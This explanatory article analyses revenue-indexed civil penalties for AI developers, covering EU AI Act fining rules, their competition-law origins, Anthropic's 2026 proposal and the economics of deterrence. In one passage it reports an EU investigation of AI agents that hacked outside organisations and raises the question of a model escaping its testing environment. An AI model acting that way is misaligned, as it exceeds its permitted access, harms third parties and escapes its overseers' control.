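# Civil penalties tied to global annual revenue for AI developers

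## What revenue-indexed penalties are and how they reached AI law

A revenue-indexed penalty is a fine whose amount or legal maximum is a percentage of a company's annual revenue. European laws call revenue "turnover", meaning total sales before costs are deducted. The European Union has fined cartels under a rule of this kind since the 1960s, and it later included similar rules in laws on personal data, online platforms and artificial intelligence. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to fine companies that provide general-purpose AI models. This is the EU AI Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and that other firms can build into many products. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

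In the United States, the frontier AI statutes enacted so far set penalties in fixed dollar amounts. They apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. One of those companies, Anthropic, proposed revenue-indexed fines in June 2026.

### Civil penalties, damages, criminal fines and orders

A civil penalty is money a company pays to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. European lawyers usually call it an "administrative fine" when an agency imposes it directly.

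Civil penalties differ from damages, which go to the people a company harmed and which a court normally measures by their loss. A civil penalty doesn't compensate anyone, and a company can owe one even if it harmed no one. For example, under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the official online text of the AI Act's fining rule for model providers, a company risks a fine for supplying misleading information or withholding a model from evaluators.

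The Commission investigates, finds the infringement and sets the fine itself, and the company can then challenge the decision in court. A criminal fine, by contrast, follows a prosecution and a conviction. The EEC Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962), which first gave the Commission the power to impose fines in general competition law, stated that fining decisions "shall not be of a criminal law nature". Both the 1962 regulation and Article 101 still require the Commission to find that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

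An order to stop serves a third purpose, which is to change what the company may do from now on. One article of Regulation No 17 let the Commission order a company to end an infringement, and another let it fine the company for having committed one. A further article allowed periodic penalty payments, which charged a company 50 to 1,000 units of account (the Community's bookkeeping currency) for each day it failed to obey. If the company then complied, the Commission could reduce the total. Article 101 of the AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments when it covers how amounts are set, but it expressly grants only the power to fine.

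For an AI developer, the order may well be a bigger threat than a fine. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission, can require corrective measures. In serious cases, according to the law-firm bulletin WSGR Data Advisor, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Three percent of a year's sales is about eleven days of sales, so a long withdrawal from a large market could cost a developer more than the largest possible fine. Ignoring a corrective measure is also grounds for a fine.

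### Three companies for the examples

Three invented companies will serve for every worked example, with €1 treated as $1 throughout.

| Company | Annual revenue | What makes it awkward | 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | $60 billion | Nothing: a stand-alone lab with large sales | $600 million |
| Developer B | $20 million | Spends $3 billion a year | $200,000 |
| Developer C | $2 billion | Belongs to a group that earns $400 billion | $20 million, or $4 billion for the group |

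A legislator drafting a percentage probably has a company like Developer A in mind. Developer B funds its training of large models with money from investors or lenders and has made few sales, so 1% of its revenue equals what it spends in about 35 minutes. Developer C is a lab inside a conglomerate. Its potential penalty is 200 times larger if the law counts the revenue of the whole "undertaking", the EU term for an economic unit that can include a parent and its subsidiaries, than if it counts only the lab's.

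### Caps, starting points and thresholds

A law may use a percentage of revenue, or a revenue figure, to cap a fine, to set the starting point for calculating it, or only to decide which companies the law covers.

The 3% in Article 101 is a cap, though some headlines report it as the fine itself. The Commission may impose fines "not exceeding" that figure, so Developer A's maximum is $1.8 billion. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, so a minor paperwork failure might cost Developer A a tiny fraction of the maximum.

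EU competition law best shows the difference between a starting point and a cap because it uses both in the same procedure. The European Commission's factsheet *Fines for breaking EU Competition Law* (2021) sets out the steps. Officials take up to 30% of the company's annual sales of the product concerned, usually 15 to 20% for cartels, and multiply it by the number of years the infringement lasted. In cartel cases they add a one-time "entry fee" of 15 to 25% of a year's sales, so that even a brief cartel is expensive. They adjust for aggravating and mitigating circumstances, and then check the total against the cap of 10% of the company's overall annual turnover. They can then reduce the fine for cooperation, settlement or inability to pay.

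Suppose Developer A has annual revenue of $60 billion and joined a price-fixing cartel in a product that brings in $10 billion of it. Officials set both the basic rate and the entry fee at 15% of the sales that the cartel affected. For a one-year cartel, the fine is $1.5 billion plus a $1.5 billion entry fee, or $3 billion. This is below the cap of $6 billion, which is a percentage of the company's total revenue. For a four-year cartel, the basic amount rises to $6 billion and the entry fee stays at $1.5 billion, so the cap reduces the fine from $7.5 billion to $6 billion.

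The same percentage can therefore produce very different penalties. Switzerland's cartel rules also use 10%, but only to limit the basic sanction, which is the starting point for calculating the final one. Droit-bilingue.ch's bilingual text of the *Cartel Act Sanctions Ordinance* (2004) sets the basic sanction at up to 10% of turnover in the relevant Swiss markets over the preceding three financial years. If Developer A earned $200 million a year in those markets, its basic sanction could reach $60 million, a hundredth of the EU cap.

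A revenue threshold determines which companies a law covers, but it doesn't set the size of the fine. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which restricts the conduct of the largest online platforms, is an example. According to *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), the version the Commission proposed in 2020 classed a platform as a "gatekeeper" if it had at least €6.5 billion in turnover and enough users in the EU, among other tests. A legislature could also combine a threshold with a fixed fine, for example by covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue and fining each of them up to $1 million per violation. That statute would exempt Developer B, but its penalty would not be revenue-indexed, because Developer A would face the same maximum as a company a hundredth of its size.

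### From coal cartels to AI models

The 10% figure predates the European Economic Community. It appears in the treaty that six states signed in 1951 to pool their coal and steel industries (English text in the European history archive CVCE, 1997). The treaty let the High Authority, a forerunner of the Commission, fine cartel members up to double their turnover in the products concerned. If the cartel's agreement aimed to restrict production, technical development or investment, the maximum could rise to 10% of the company's total annual turnover. One plausible reason is that a cartel formed to suppress output may have few sales to measure.

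Regulation No 17 brought percentage-based fines into general competition law in 1962. The European Commission could impose between 1,000 and 1 million units of account, or a larger sum up to 10% of the previous year's turnover. The Council replaced that regulation in December 2002 but kept the 10% limit, which appears in the consolidated text of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2009). On its page about fines under the newer regulation, the Commission says they are meant to punish the companies that broke the rules and to deter both them and others.

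For decades this was mainly a tool against cartels and monopolists. It then spread:

- In 2012 the EU applied it to aviation safety, with fines of up to 4% of annual income or turnover for certificate holders that broke the rules intentionally or negligently.
- The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, followed in April 2016 with a top tier of 4% of worldwide turnover, and it took effect in May 2018.
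- The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, governs how online platforms handle illegal content and other risks, and its fines go up to 6%.
- The Digital Markets Act, adopted the same year, goes up to 10% for a first infringement.
- The UK's Online Safety Act of October 2023 lets the regulator Ofcom fine online services up to 10% of worldwide revenue.
- The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, as the Council of the European Union (2026) recorded in the regulation that later amended it.

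The aviation case is in some ways the closest to AI. Cartels raise their profits by overcharging customers, so it makes sense to link their fines to sales. An aviation safety breach may bring in no extra sales, and the same is true when an AI developer skips a safety evaluation.

The GDPR mattered more politically. Siegmann and Anderljung recall that in 2019 Ursula von der Leyen and Angela Merkel, then two of Europe's most powerful politicians, called for a "GDPR for AI". The legal drafting goes back further. Article 101 of the AI Act closely resembles the fining article of Regulation No 17, from 1962. Both require intention or negligence, base the fine on the previous year's turnover, and direct the Commission to consider gravity and duration. Both also give the EU's Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, which under Article 101 means that the Court can cancel, reduce or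 increase it. Article 101 sets a lower percentage. It also requires the Commission to take account of commitments that a provider made under a code of practice, a requirement the 1962 article did not have.

### The start of fining in August 2026

Providers of new general-purpose AI models had to meet their obligations under the AI Act from 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to fine them for a breach until twelve months later. Most of the Act's penalties chapter began to apply on the same day as the obligations. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* makes an exception for Article 101, which covers fines for these providers.

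In the meantime, the Commission could still use the Digital Services Act, a platform law with its own revenue-indexed fines, against some AI products. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation under that act into the social network X over its AI tool Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The AI Act's fines for model providers did not yet exist. This route works only where the AI company also runs or supplies a platform or search engine.

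The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* give that date for enforcement "including with fines", and a package of amendments adopted in 2026 kept it while postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the Office's powers, including fines, among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

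So far the Office has used its milder powers. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says more than 30 companies received them, but dates the letters to 1 September. A wrong or incomplete answer to such a request can itself lead to a fine.

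The Act faced a harder test in the autumn, when the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still described the Commission as questioning the two companies, and no fine under Article 101 had become public by early December. The uncertainty over coverage matters more than the percentage, because a regulator cannot fine a company 3% of its turnover, however large, if the law does not cover the conduct.

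American legislators have so far stayed with fixed sums. A bill that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September 2026 would create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. Mills reports that it would also allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Developer A takes in that much revenue in a little over two minutes, while a single violation lasting 80 days could cost Developer B a full year's revenue.

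## Why a fine would rise with an AI developer's revenue

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would replace fixed fines with penalties that rise with a company's revenue. The economic argument for this is narrower than the usual appeal to fairness between large and small companies. A fine deters when breaking a rule costs the company more than it gains, so a fine set as a percentage of revenue works well only to the extent that those gains also rise with revenue.

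### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommended letting a government agency seek civil penalties from developers that fail to conduct required evaluations, report incidents or publish a safety framework, which is a developer's public account of how it assesses catastrophic risks and decides what to build and release. Anthropic wrote that the penalties "should escalate with repeated violations and scale with global annual revenue".

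Anthropic gave no rate, minimum or cap. It didn't specify whether revenue would determine the fine itself or only the maximum, which year's revenue would count, or whether a report that arrives 30 days late is one violation or 30. The wording would allow a rate of 0.1%, which would cost Developer A $60 million, or a rate of 10%, which would cost it $6 billion.

The framework has no rule for corporate groups either. Its duties would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The fine, however, would be based on global revenue, not just AI revenue. Developer C would qualify on its own $2 billion of sales, but it is unclear from the text whether its parent's $400 billion would count towards the fine.

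The penalty clause also omits several duties that Anthropic's framework would place on developers: publishing a risk report at least every six months, issuing a "system card" describing each major new model, and maintaining a security programme. Lying in the annual compliance certificate would carry separate civil penalties, with no mention of revenue.

The framework treats the release of a dangerous model separately. Anthropic's options for legislators include fines for deploying models "with inadequately mitigated risks", again without a link to revenue. However, the web page that introduces the framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, attaches the revenue-linked penalties to the government's power to "block or deter" dangerous deployments. A legislator who read only the web page would think the proposal was tougher than it is in the framework, because a late incident report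 and the release of a model that can help build a biological weapon call for very different fines.

### The October draft bill

Anthropic later turned the framework into a draft bill and circulated it in Congress, and Politico published the text on 16 October 2026. It is unclear whether the draft kept the revenue link, and two company statements about it are consistent with a percentage, a fixed sum or something in between. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals outlined in" the framework. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reproduces and criticises a more guarded statement by Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, who called the draft a translation of the framework's ideas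 but added that it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law.

The public argument was mostly about other matters. Cimino counted four main criticisms, about the overriding of state laws, the procedure for blocking a model, the level of risk that would justify a block, and how the rules could change over time. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic would rewrite the wording on state laws.

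The dispute over blocking still bears on fines. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by petitioning a federal court, and only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would owe no deference to the department's view and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer. Hashim judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026. Cimino replied that courts should apply a meaningful standard, though not one so high that officials never use the power. If officials can rarely stop a release, fines have to do more to deter developers, and the missing percentage matters more.

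Anthropic has given a general reason for treating companies differently by size. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies while "*advantaging* smaller competitors", and pointed to exemptions based on revenue and spending (Fortune, 2026). A revenue-indexed penalty has a similar effect because the company with the lowest sales pays the least. That may be good competition policy, but it doesn't show that this company needs the least deterrence.

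### The difficulty of calibrating a fixed fine

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) argued earlier for percentage fines to enforce a more modest rule. It proposed that governments keep databases of frontier models and require developers to register each model before release. It concluded that fixed fines for not registering would be hard to calibrate, because small teams with little money have released some models for academic purposes, while many of the largest models come from labs with immense resources. A $1 million fine might close a small team's project, but Developer A takes in that much in about nine minutes. The paper argued that a percentage of turnover keeps the effect proportional to a company's size and financial capacity.

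McKernon and colleagues didn't put much weight on this, and their final recommendation was "some percentage of annual turnover or a daily fixed fine", depending on how severe and frequent the violations were. They wanted most of the pressure on developers to come from customers. Businesses would have to check that any model they used was on the register, and could face fines if they didn't, so an unregistered model would lose much of its market. This approach needs fewer officials, because a phone maker that risks a penalty for offering an unregistered model has its own reason to check.

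The precedents they chose are open to objection because only one of them, the GDPR, is a law that sets a percentage of revenue. The others were Pfizer, which paid $2.3 billion in 2009 for promoting drugs for unapproved uses (4.6% of its turnover), and Volkswagen, which paid $4.3 billion for cheating on emissions tests (about 1.9% of its sales). They themselves say that Volkswagen's penalties depended on the number of vehicles affected. Large companies can evidently owe several percent of their revenue under laws that never mention revenue, provided that the way those laws count violations produces a large enough total.

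A coverage threshold also removes part of the problem. Anthropic's scope rules would exempt the academic team, so no single sum would have to suit both it and Developer A. The remaining range is wide, since Developer A earns 120 times as much as a company at the $500 million threshold. But a legislature could handle that range by setting a high fixed cap and trusting the regulator to ask less of smaller companies. An indexed cap mainly protects those smaller companies from a regulator they don't trust.

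A deeper objection is that fines taking the same share of revenue don't necessarily deter equally. Suppose that skipping the same test would earn two companies $400 million each. If both only compare expected gains with expected losses, the same dollar fine deters both, even if one company is 50 times larger. A company's size matters only if something else relevant to the fine varies with it.

### How large a fine has to be

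The economist Gary Becker set out the standard approach in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968), and A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell later developed it into a broader theory of public enforcement. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a rule, F the fine, and p the probability that the regulator finds the breach and makes the fine stick. A company that breaks the rule gains G and loses F with probability p, so its expected profit from the breach is G − pF. It does better to comply when

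pF > G, or equivalently F > G/p.

Suppose skipping a month of safety testing lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $400 million in profit. If the regulator catches one such breach in four, the fine has to exceed $400 million ÷ 0.25, or $1.6 billion, to deter it. A fine equal to the gain would leave the company with an expected profit of $300 million. A fixed fine of $1 million would deter only breaches that gain the company less than $250,000.

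With a 3% cap like the EU's, a regulator could impose the necessary fine on Developer A, whose maximum is $1.8 billion, but not on a lab with $20 billion in revenue, whose maximum is $600 million. If that lab broke the rule, it would expect to gain $400 million and lose $150 million, for an average net gain of $250 million.

The result depends heavily on the chance of being caught. The table keeps the gain at $400 million.

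| Chance of a fine | The fine must exceed | Share of Developer A's revenue | Share of revenue for a $20 billion lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $0.8 billion | 1.3% | 4% |
| 25% | $1.6 billion | 2.7% | 8% |
| 10% | $4 billion | 6.7% | 20% |
| 5% | $8 billion | 13.3% | 40% |

Even for Developer A, the cap is only just high enough for a fine to be a deterrent. If the chance of a fine falls from 25% to 20%, the necessary fine rises to $2 billion, which is above the cap. Comparing the necessary fine with the cap also assumes that the regulator imposes something close to the maximum.

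If the chance of a fine is p and the cap is a share r of revenue R, the largest expected fine is p × r × R, and the law can deter only violations that gain the company less than that. With a 25% chance of a fine and a 3% cap, the gain has to be below 0.75% of revenue, which is $450 million for Developer A and $150 million for the lab with $20 billion in revenue. A percentage cap is therefore equally strict with both companies only if the gain from breaking the rule grows in proportion to revenue.

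The probability of detection, p, also differs among the violations Anthropic listed. A failure to publish a safety framework is obvious, so p is close to 1 and the fine needs to be only a little larger than the gain. An incident that a developer conceals may never be discovered. If staying silent is worth $50 million and the chance of discovery is 5%, the fine has to exceed $1 billion. Applying one rate to both violations would punish the visible one too heavily or the hidden one too lightly. Other parts of the framework would raise p, in particular the whistleblower protections and the requirement to let outside evaluators examine models.

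Raising the rate for repeat violations fits the basic theory less well. If every violation brings the same gain and the same risk of discovery, the first and third should carry the same fine. One defence is that a repeat offence is evidence that the previous fine was too small. But suppose the rate is 1% for a first violation, 2% for a second and 3% for a third. With a one-in-four chance of a fine each time, Developer A's expected penalties are $150 million, $300 million and $450 million. Only the third exceeds the $400 million gain. The prospect of a higher rate later makes a first violation somewhat less attractive, though probably not by much if the company sees its current release as decisive. When the risk is catastrophic, the first violation might also be the one that causes the catastrophe.

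The formula assumes that a company maximizes expected profit, which is only roughly true of real companies. Executives may care more about their own careers than about a fine that shareholders will pay. Discovery can also cost the company money beyond the fine. If Developer A would lose contracts worth $500 million in profit when the breach became public, the necessary fine would fall from $1.6 billion to $1.1 billion.

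### Revenue as a stand-in for gain, harm and ability to pay

Regulators rarely know G, but they know revenue or can find it out. The practical case for a revenue-indexed penalty is that they can use revenue to infer something about the quantities they can't observe.

Revenue is most useful for estimating the gain from an early release. If a new model raises a company's sales by 10%, a month's head start is worth $500 million in sales to Developer A and about $167 million to the lab with $20 billion in annual revenue. This gain rises in proportion to revenue, so a percentage cap suits both companies. The direct savings from skipping a test depend little on revenue. A $20 million evaluation costs about the same whoever runs it, because the price depends on the model and the thoroughness of the testing. Gains that depend on future sales, such as impressing investors or catching up with a rival,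 may well be largest for a company that has sold little so far.

Harm matters because Becker, Polinsky and Shavell wanted to deter only violations that harm others more than they benefit the company. In their basic model, the ideal fine is therefore the harm divided by the probability of punishment, H/p. Suppose that skipping the month of testing adds one percentage point to the chance of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, and at p = 0.25 the fine should be $4 billion. If skipping adds only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected harm is $100 million and the fine should be $400 million. Developer A would then skip the test, and under the theory that would be the right outcome. Few legislators would be comfortable with that, particularly since nobody can estimate such probabilities well.

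Fines based on harm have one advantage, which Polinsky and Shavell pointed out in a 1994 paper on whether liability should be based on the victim's harm or the injurer's gain. If officials underestimate the gain even slightly, a fine based on it can fail to deter. For example, if they put the gain at $400 million when it is $440 million, a fine of $1.6 billion has an expected cost of $400 million, and the company goes ahead. When the harm is much larger than the gain, a fine based on harm still deters despite an error of this size.

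Revenue is a poor guide to catastrophic harm, however. A company with more sales usually has more users, and so more chances for ordinary harms such as bad advice or fraud. But one user may be enough for a biological attack, and a thief can steal a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) even if the developer has no customers. Anthropic acknowledged that training dangerous models may take less computation over time, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make more sense. If the computation needed does fall, the link between a developer's size and the damage its models could do will weaken further.

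Ability to pay is probably the most intuitive reason for basing fines on revenue, but revenue measures it only loosely because it doesn't account for costs. If Developer A spends $40 billion a year, a fine of $1.8 billion takes 9% of its $20 billion profit. If it spends $65 billion, the same fine adds to a $5 billion loss that investors or lenders have to cover. Profit would still be a worse basis for fining AI developers. A lab that spends all its income on computing power has no profit, so a fine set as a share of profit would be zero. Companies can also reduce their reported profit more easily than their sales. A separate problem is that for labs with almost no revenue, such as Developer B, any plausible percentage would produce a fine too small to matter.

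### Effects on prices and low-margin companies

In *The Distortive Effects of Antitrust Fines Based on Revenue* (2013), the economists Vasiliki Bageri, Yannis Katsoulacos and Giancarlo Spagnolo modelled cartels whose fines depend on sales instead of on the profit from collusion. They used simulations based on market data to estimate the size of the distortions, and concluded that such rules could substantially reduce social welfare.

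They find that a cartel the fine fails to deter will charge even more than a monopolist would, because raising the price above the monopoly level reduces sales revenue and so reduces the expected fine. In an invented example, each unit costs $20 to make, and customers buy 100 − P units at a price of P dollars. A monopolist maximises (P − 20)(100 − P) by charging $60. With an expected fine of 10% of revenue, the company expects to keep 90 cents of each dollar of sales but still pays all its costs. It therefore maximises 0.9P(100 − P) − 20(100 − P), and the best price rises to about $61.11. An expected fine of 10% of profit would have left the price at $60.

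This matters less for AI developers than for cartels. A one-in-four chance of a 3% fine is an expected charge of 0.75% of revenue, which in the same example would raise the price by about eight cents. Only a company that planned to break the rules would have reason to raise its price in this way.

Bageri and colleagues found that fines based on revenue fall hardest on businesses with large sales and thin margins, such as those near the end of a supply chain. If two developers each have $60 billion in revenue, and one keeps 30% of it as profit and the other 5%, a fine of $1.8 billion takes 10% of the first company's annual profit and 60% of the second's. The second company also has less to gain from an early release. If releasing early would bring each company $1 billion in extra sales at its usual margin, the first would gain $300 million and the second $50 million. At p = 0.25, a fine of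 2% of revenue would deter the first, while a third of a percent would deter the second.

A legislature that sets one percentage for every company will therefore be either too lenient with the profitable company or too harsh with the other. Harshness does little damage when the duty is clear, such as publishing a safety framework, because a company can avoid the fine by publishing. Vague duties are more dangerous, because a developer that can't tell whether a regulator will consider its risks "inadequately mitigated" may hold back safe models to avoid a penalty worth 60% of its profit.

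Bageri and colleagues also criticised caps based on a company's total sales, because a specialised company reaches such a cap sooner than a diversified one that did the same thing. In AI, such a cap would favour a stand-alone lab over one inside a conglomerate if the law counts the whole group's sales.

### Harms larger than the company

Even a regulator that knew the right fine might be unable to collect it, a problem Shavell analysed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company can't lose more than it owns, so it has no more financial reason to prevent a disaster that would cost ten times its assets than one that would cost all of them. It therefore spends too little on preventing the larger disaster.

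Suppose that Developer A is worth $200 billion and that skipping its month of testing adds a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm to the world is $1 billion, well above the $400 million that the company gains. But even if courts took everything the company had, its expected loss would be only $200 million, so it would skip the testing. A fine of 3% of revenue that applied only after a catastrophe would deter it even less, because the company would lose at most $1.8 billion, far less than it could pay, and its expected cost would be $1.8 million.

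The usual answer is to penalise the missing precaution without waiting for harm. Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation has an advantage over liability when injurers can't pay for all the harm they cause. If the regulator detects a skipped test one time in four, whether or not a disaster follows, a $1.8 billion fine has an expected cost of $450 million, which is enough to outweigh the gain. The expected fine has to match the benefit of skipping the test, which is far smaller than the cost of a catastrophe. The three failures listed in Anthropic's penalty clause fit this approach, since a developer can commit any of them without anyone dying.

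This works only as well as the required precautions. If a required evaluation would miss the danger, a developer can comply fully and still cause harm it can't pay for. Anthropic proposed that compliance with a federal regime shouldn't by itself protect a developer from liability under state law, which would keep damages available on top of civil penalties. But damages, like penalties, are limited by the company's assets, so victims or the state would still bear the rest of the loss.

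### Racing between developers

Competition can make the gain much larger than the $400 million in the examples so far, a figure based only on the company's own plans. When a rival is about to release a similar model, a developer that delays by a month may lose customers who sign long contracts elsewhere and don't come back.

If two labs the size of Developer A compete, releasing a month early is still worth $400 million to either of them. If only one releases early, it also permanently takes $600 million of business from the other. Skipping the test is therefore worth $1 billion to a lab whatever its rival does, because the lab gains the early sales and either takes business from a rival that waits or avoids losing business to one that skips. At p = 0.25, the necessary fine rises from $1.6 billion to $4 billion, or 6.7% of revenue.

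With a 3% cap, each lab faces an expected fine of $450 million, which is less than the $1 billion at stake, so both skip the test. Since they release at the same time, neither takes customers from the other, and each ends up with $400 million in early sales minus $450 million in expected fines. Each would have been $50 million better off if both had waited.

Theoretical work on AI races supports a similar conclusion. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can get ahead by skimping on safety. They found that the danger can increase when there are more teams or when the teams know more about one another's capabilities. Laws that require developers to publish information about their capabilities could therefore add to the danger. The model assumes that the winner builds something transformative, and the prize in an ordinary product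 launch is smaller. A real developer's gain from a month's lead would have to be measured, and it probably varies from one release to the next.

Racing also weakens the case for using revenue to measure the gain. The $600 million prize depends on the customers a lab could win, and its current sales may not predict that well. A lab with $20 billion in revenue competing for the same prize would need to face a fine of 20% of its revenue.

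Instead of raising the percentage, a regulator could take away the prize. Suppose it could also make a lab it caught, out of the two, give up the whole $1 billion, for instance by ordering the lab to withdraw the model before customers had committed. With the $1.8 billion fine alone, a lab prefers to wait only if the chance of being caught exceeds 56%. Adding the order lowers that threshold to 36%.

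## How the maximum penalty is set

The 3% in Article 101 is only half of the rule. The other half is a fixed sum of €15 million, which determines the maximum for any company with low sales. The AI Act, the GDPR and the UK's Online Safety Act all combine a percentage and a fixed sum in the same way:

cap = max(fixed sum, r × worldwide turnover)

Here r is the percentage that the legislature chose, and "max" means the higher of the two amounts.

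Worldwide turnover means sales in every country, usually in the preceding financial year, which can understate the size of a fast-growing lab. A cap set as a percentage of worldwide sales can be a much larger percentage of a company's local sales. If Developer A makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, a cap of 3% of worldwide turnover equals 15% of its EU sales. If it makes only 2% of its sales there, the cap exceeds a year of EU sales, and leaving the market might look cheaper than risking the maximum penalty. A legislature could count only local sales, as Switzerland does for cartels, but a developer with few local customers would then have a tiny cap, even if its model could endanger people who had never bought anything from it.

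The fixed sum keeps the cap from falling towards zero when a company's sales are low. A regulator can still impose a smaller fine, such as €10,000, because the fixed sum affects only the maximum. The two parts of the formula are equal when turnover is the fixed sum divided by r, which for Article 101 is €15 million ÷ 0.03, or €500 million. The cap is €15 million up to that turnover and rises by €3 million for each additional €100 million.

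Companies with less than €500 million in revenue can therefore face a higher cap, as a share of revenue, than the largest labs do. For a developer with €160 million in sales, a €15 million cap is 9.4% of revenue.

### Article 101: one cap for every breach by a model provider

Developer A's cap under Article 101 is $1.8 billion, far above the fixed sum of €15 million. For Developer B, 3% of its $20 million revenue is only $600,000, so the fixed sum is the cap. That is three quarters of Developer B's annual revenue but less than two days of its spending.

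The European Commission's text of Article 101 lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the Act's rules for general-purpose models, failing to answer a request for information or answering it wrongly, ignoring a measure the Commission has requested, and refusing access for an evaluation. All four have the same cap, so a developer that gives an incomplete answer to a request for information faces the same maximum fine as one that releases a model without assessing its most serious risks. The actual fines would differ only if the Commission judged one breach to be more serious than the other.

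### Article 99: three tiers for AI systems

Article 101 covers models, meaning the trained networks themselves. Article 99 covers AI systems, which are products that use a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A company that trains a model and also sells a chatbot built on it has to comply with both sets of rules.

In the amended text of the Act's penalties chapter, *Chapter XII*, Article 99 has three caps, each of them the higher of a percentage and a fixed sum:

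- 7% or €35 million for practices that the Act bans outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation.
- 3% or €15 million for breaches of the duties on high-risk systems, which bind the companies that make, import, distribute or use them and the bodies that certify them. The same cap applies to transparency duties, such as marking AI-generated images.
- 1% or €7.5 million for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to an authority or certifying body that has asked for it.

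Developer A's maximum penalties are $4.2 billion, $1.8 billion and $600 million, from the highest tier to the lowest. The percentage-based cap exceeds the fixed sum when turnover is above €500 million for the two higher tiers and above €750 million for the lowest.

The 7% tier now matters more to AI developers than it did when the Act passed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the package of amendments adopted in July, bans supplying systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for that purpose, as well as general image generators if such output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Since these additions to the Act's banned practices took effect on 2 December 2026, a developer with weak filters can face the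 Act's highest cap even if it did not intend to make such a tool.

Much of the 3% tier, by contrast, does not apply yet, because the main duties on high-risk systems start in December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, as WSGR Data Advisor noted, although generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output.

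Member states write the detailed rules for Article 99 fines, and national authorities or courts normally impose them. National governments have no such role under Article 101.

### The lower figure for small companies

Article 99 reverses the formula for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), so that their cap is the lower of the two amounts:

cap = min(fixed sum, r × worldwide turnover)

Under the EU's standard definition, an SME has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. For a company with €50 million in turnover, even 7% is €3.5 million, a tenth of the fixed sum, so the percentage sets the cap for nearly every SME.

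The 2026 amendments extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the SME definition but have fewer than 750 staff and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The extension covers the 3% and 1% tiers but not the 7% tier. According to the preamble to the EU's amending regulation, these companies face administrative burdens similar to those of SMEs, and the change should ease the move from SME to small mid-cap.

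Developer B could fall into either category or neither, depending on how many people it employs. This assumes it has no parent or large shareholder whose staff and sales would also count. Its $3 billion of annual spending doesn't disqualify it, because a company that meets the turnover limit can have a balance sheet of any size.

| Breach by Developer B | Fewer than 250 staff | 250 to 749 staff | 750 staff or more |
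|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practice | €1.4 million | €35 million | €35 million |
| High-risk or transparency duty | €600,000 | €600,000 | €15 million |
| Wrong information | €200,000 | €200,000 | €7.5 million |

The amendments moved the sudden jump in the cap from 250 to 750 staff for the two lower tiers and left it at 250 for banned practices, where the cap rises 25-fold. Staff numbers are a fair sign of size for an ordinary software company but a poor one for an AI lab, which can spend billions on computing power with a couple of hundred employees.

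Article 101 has no such rule. The SME provision applies to "each fine referred to in this Article", meaning Article 99, and the 2026 amendments didn't add an equivalent for model providers. If Developer B has 200 staff, it risks a fine of up to €600,000 for failing to mark its chatbot's output and up to €15 million for a breach involving the underlying model. The difference is defensible, since a small team with enough computing power can train a dangerous model. But a start-up that reads a summary of the Act mentioning only Article 99 might wrongly assume that the lower figure protects it in both cases.

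### Article 75c: the AI Office's power to fine AI systems

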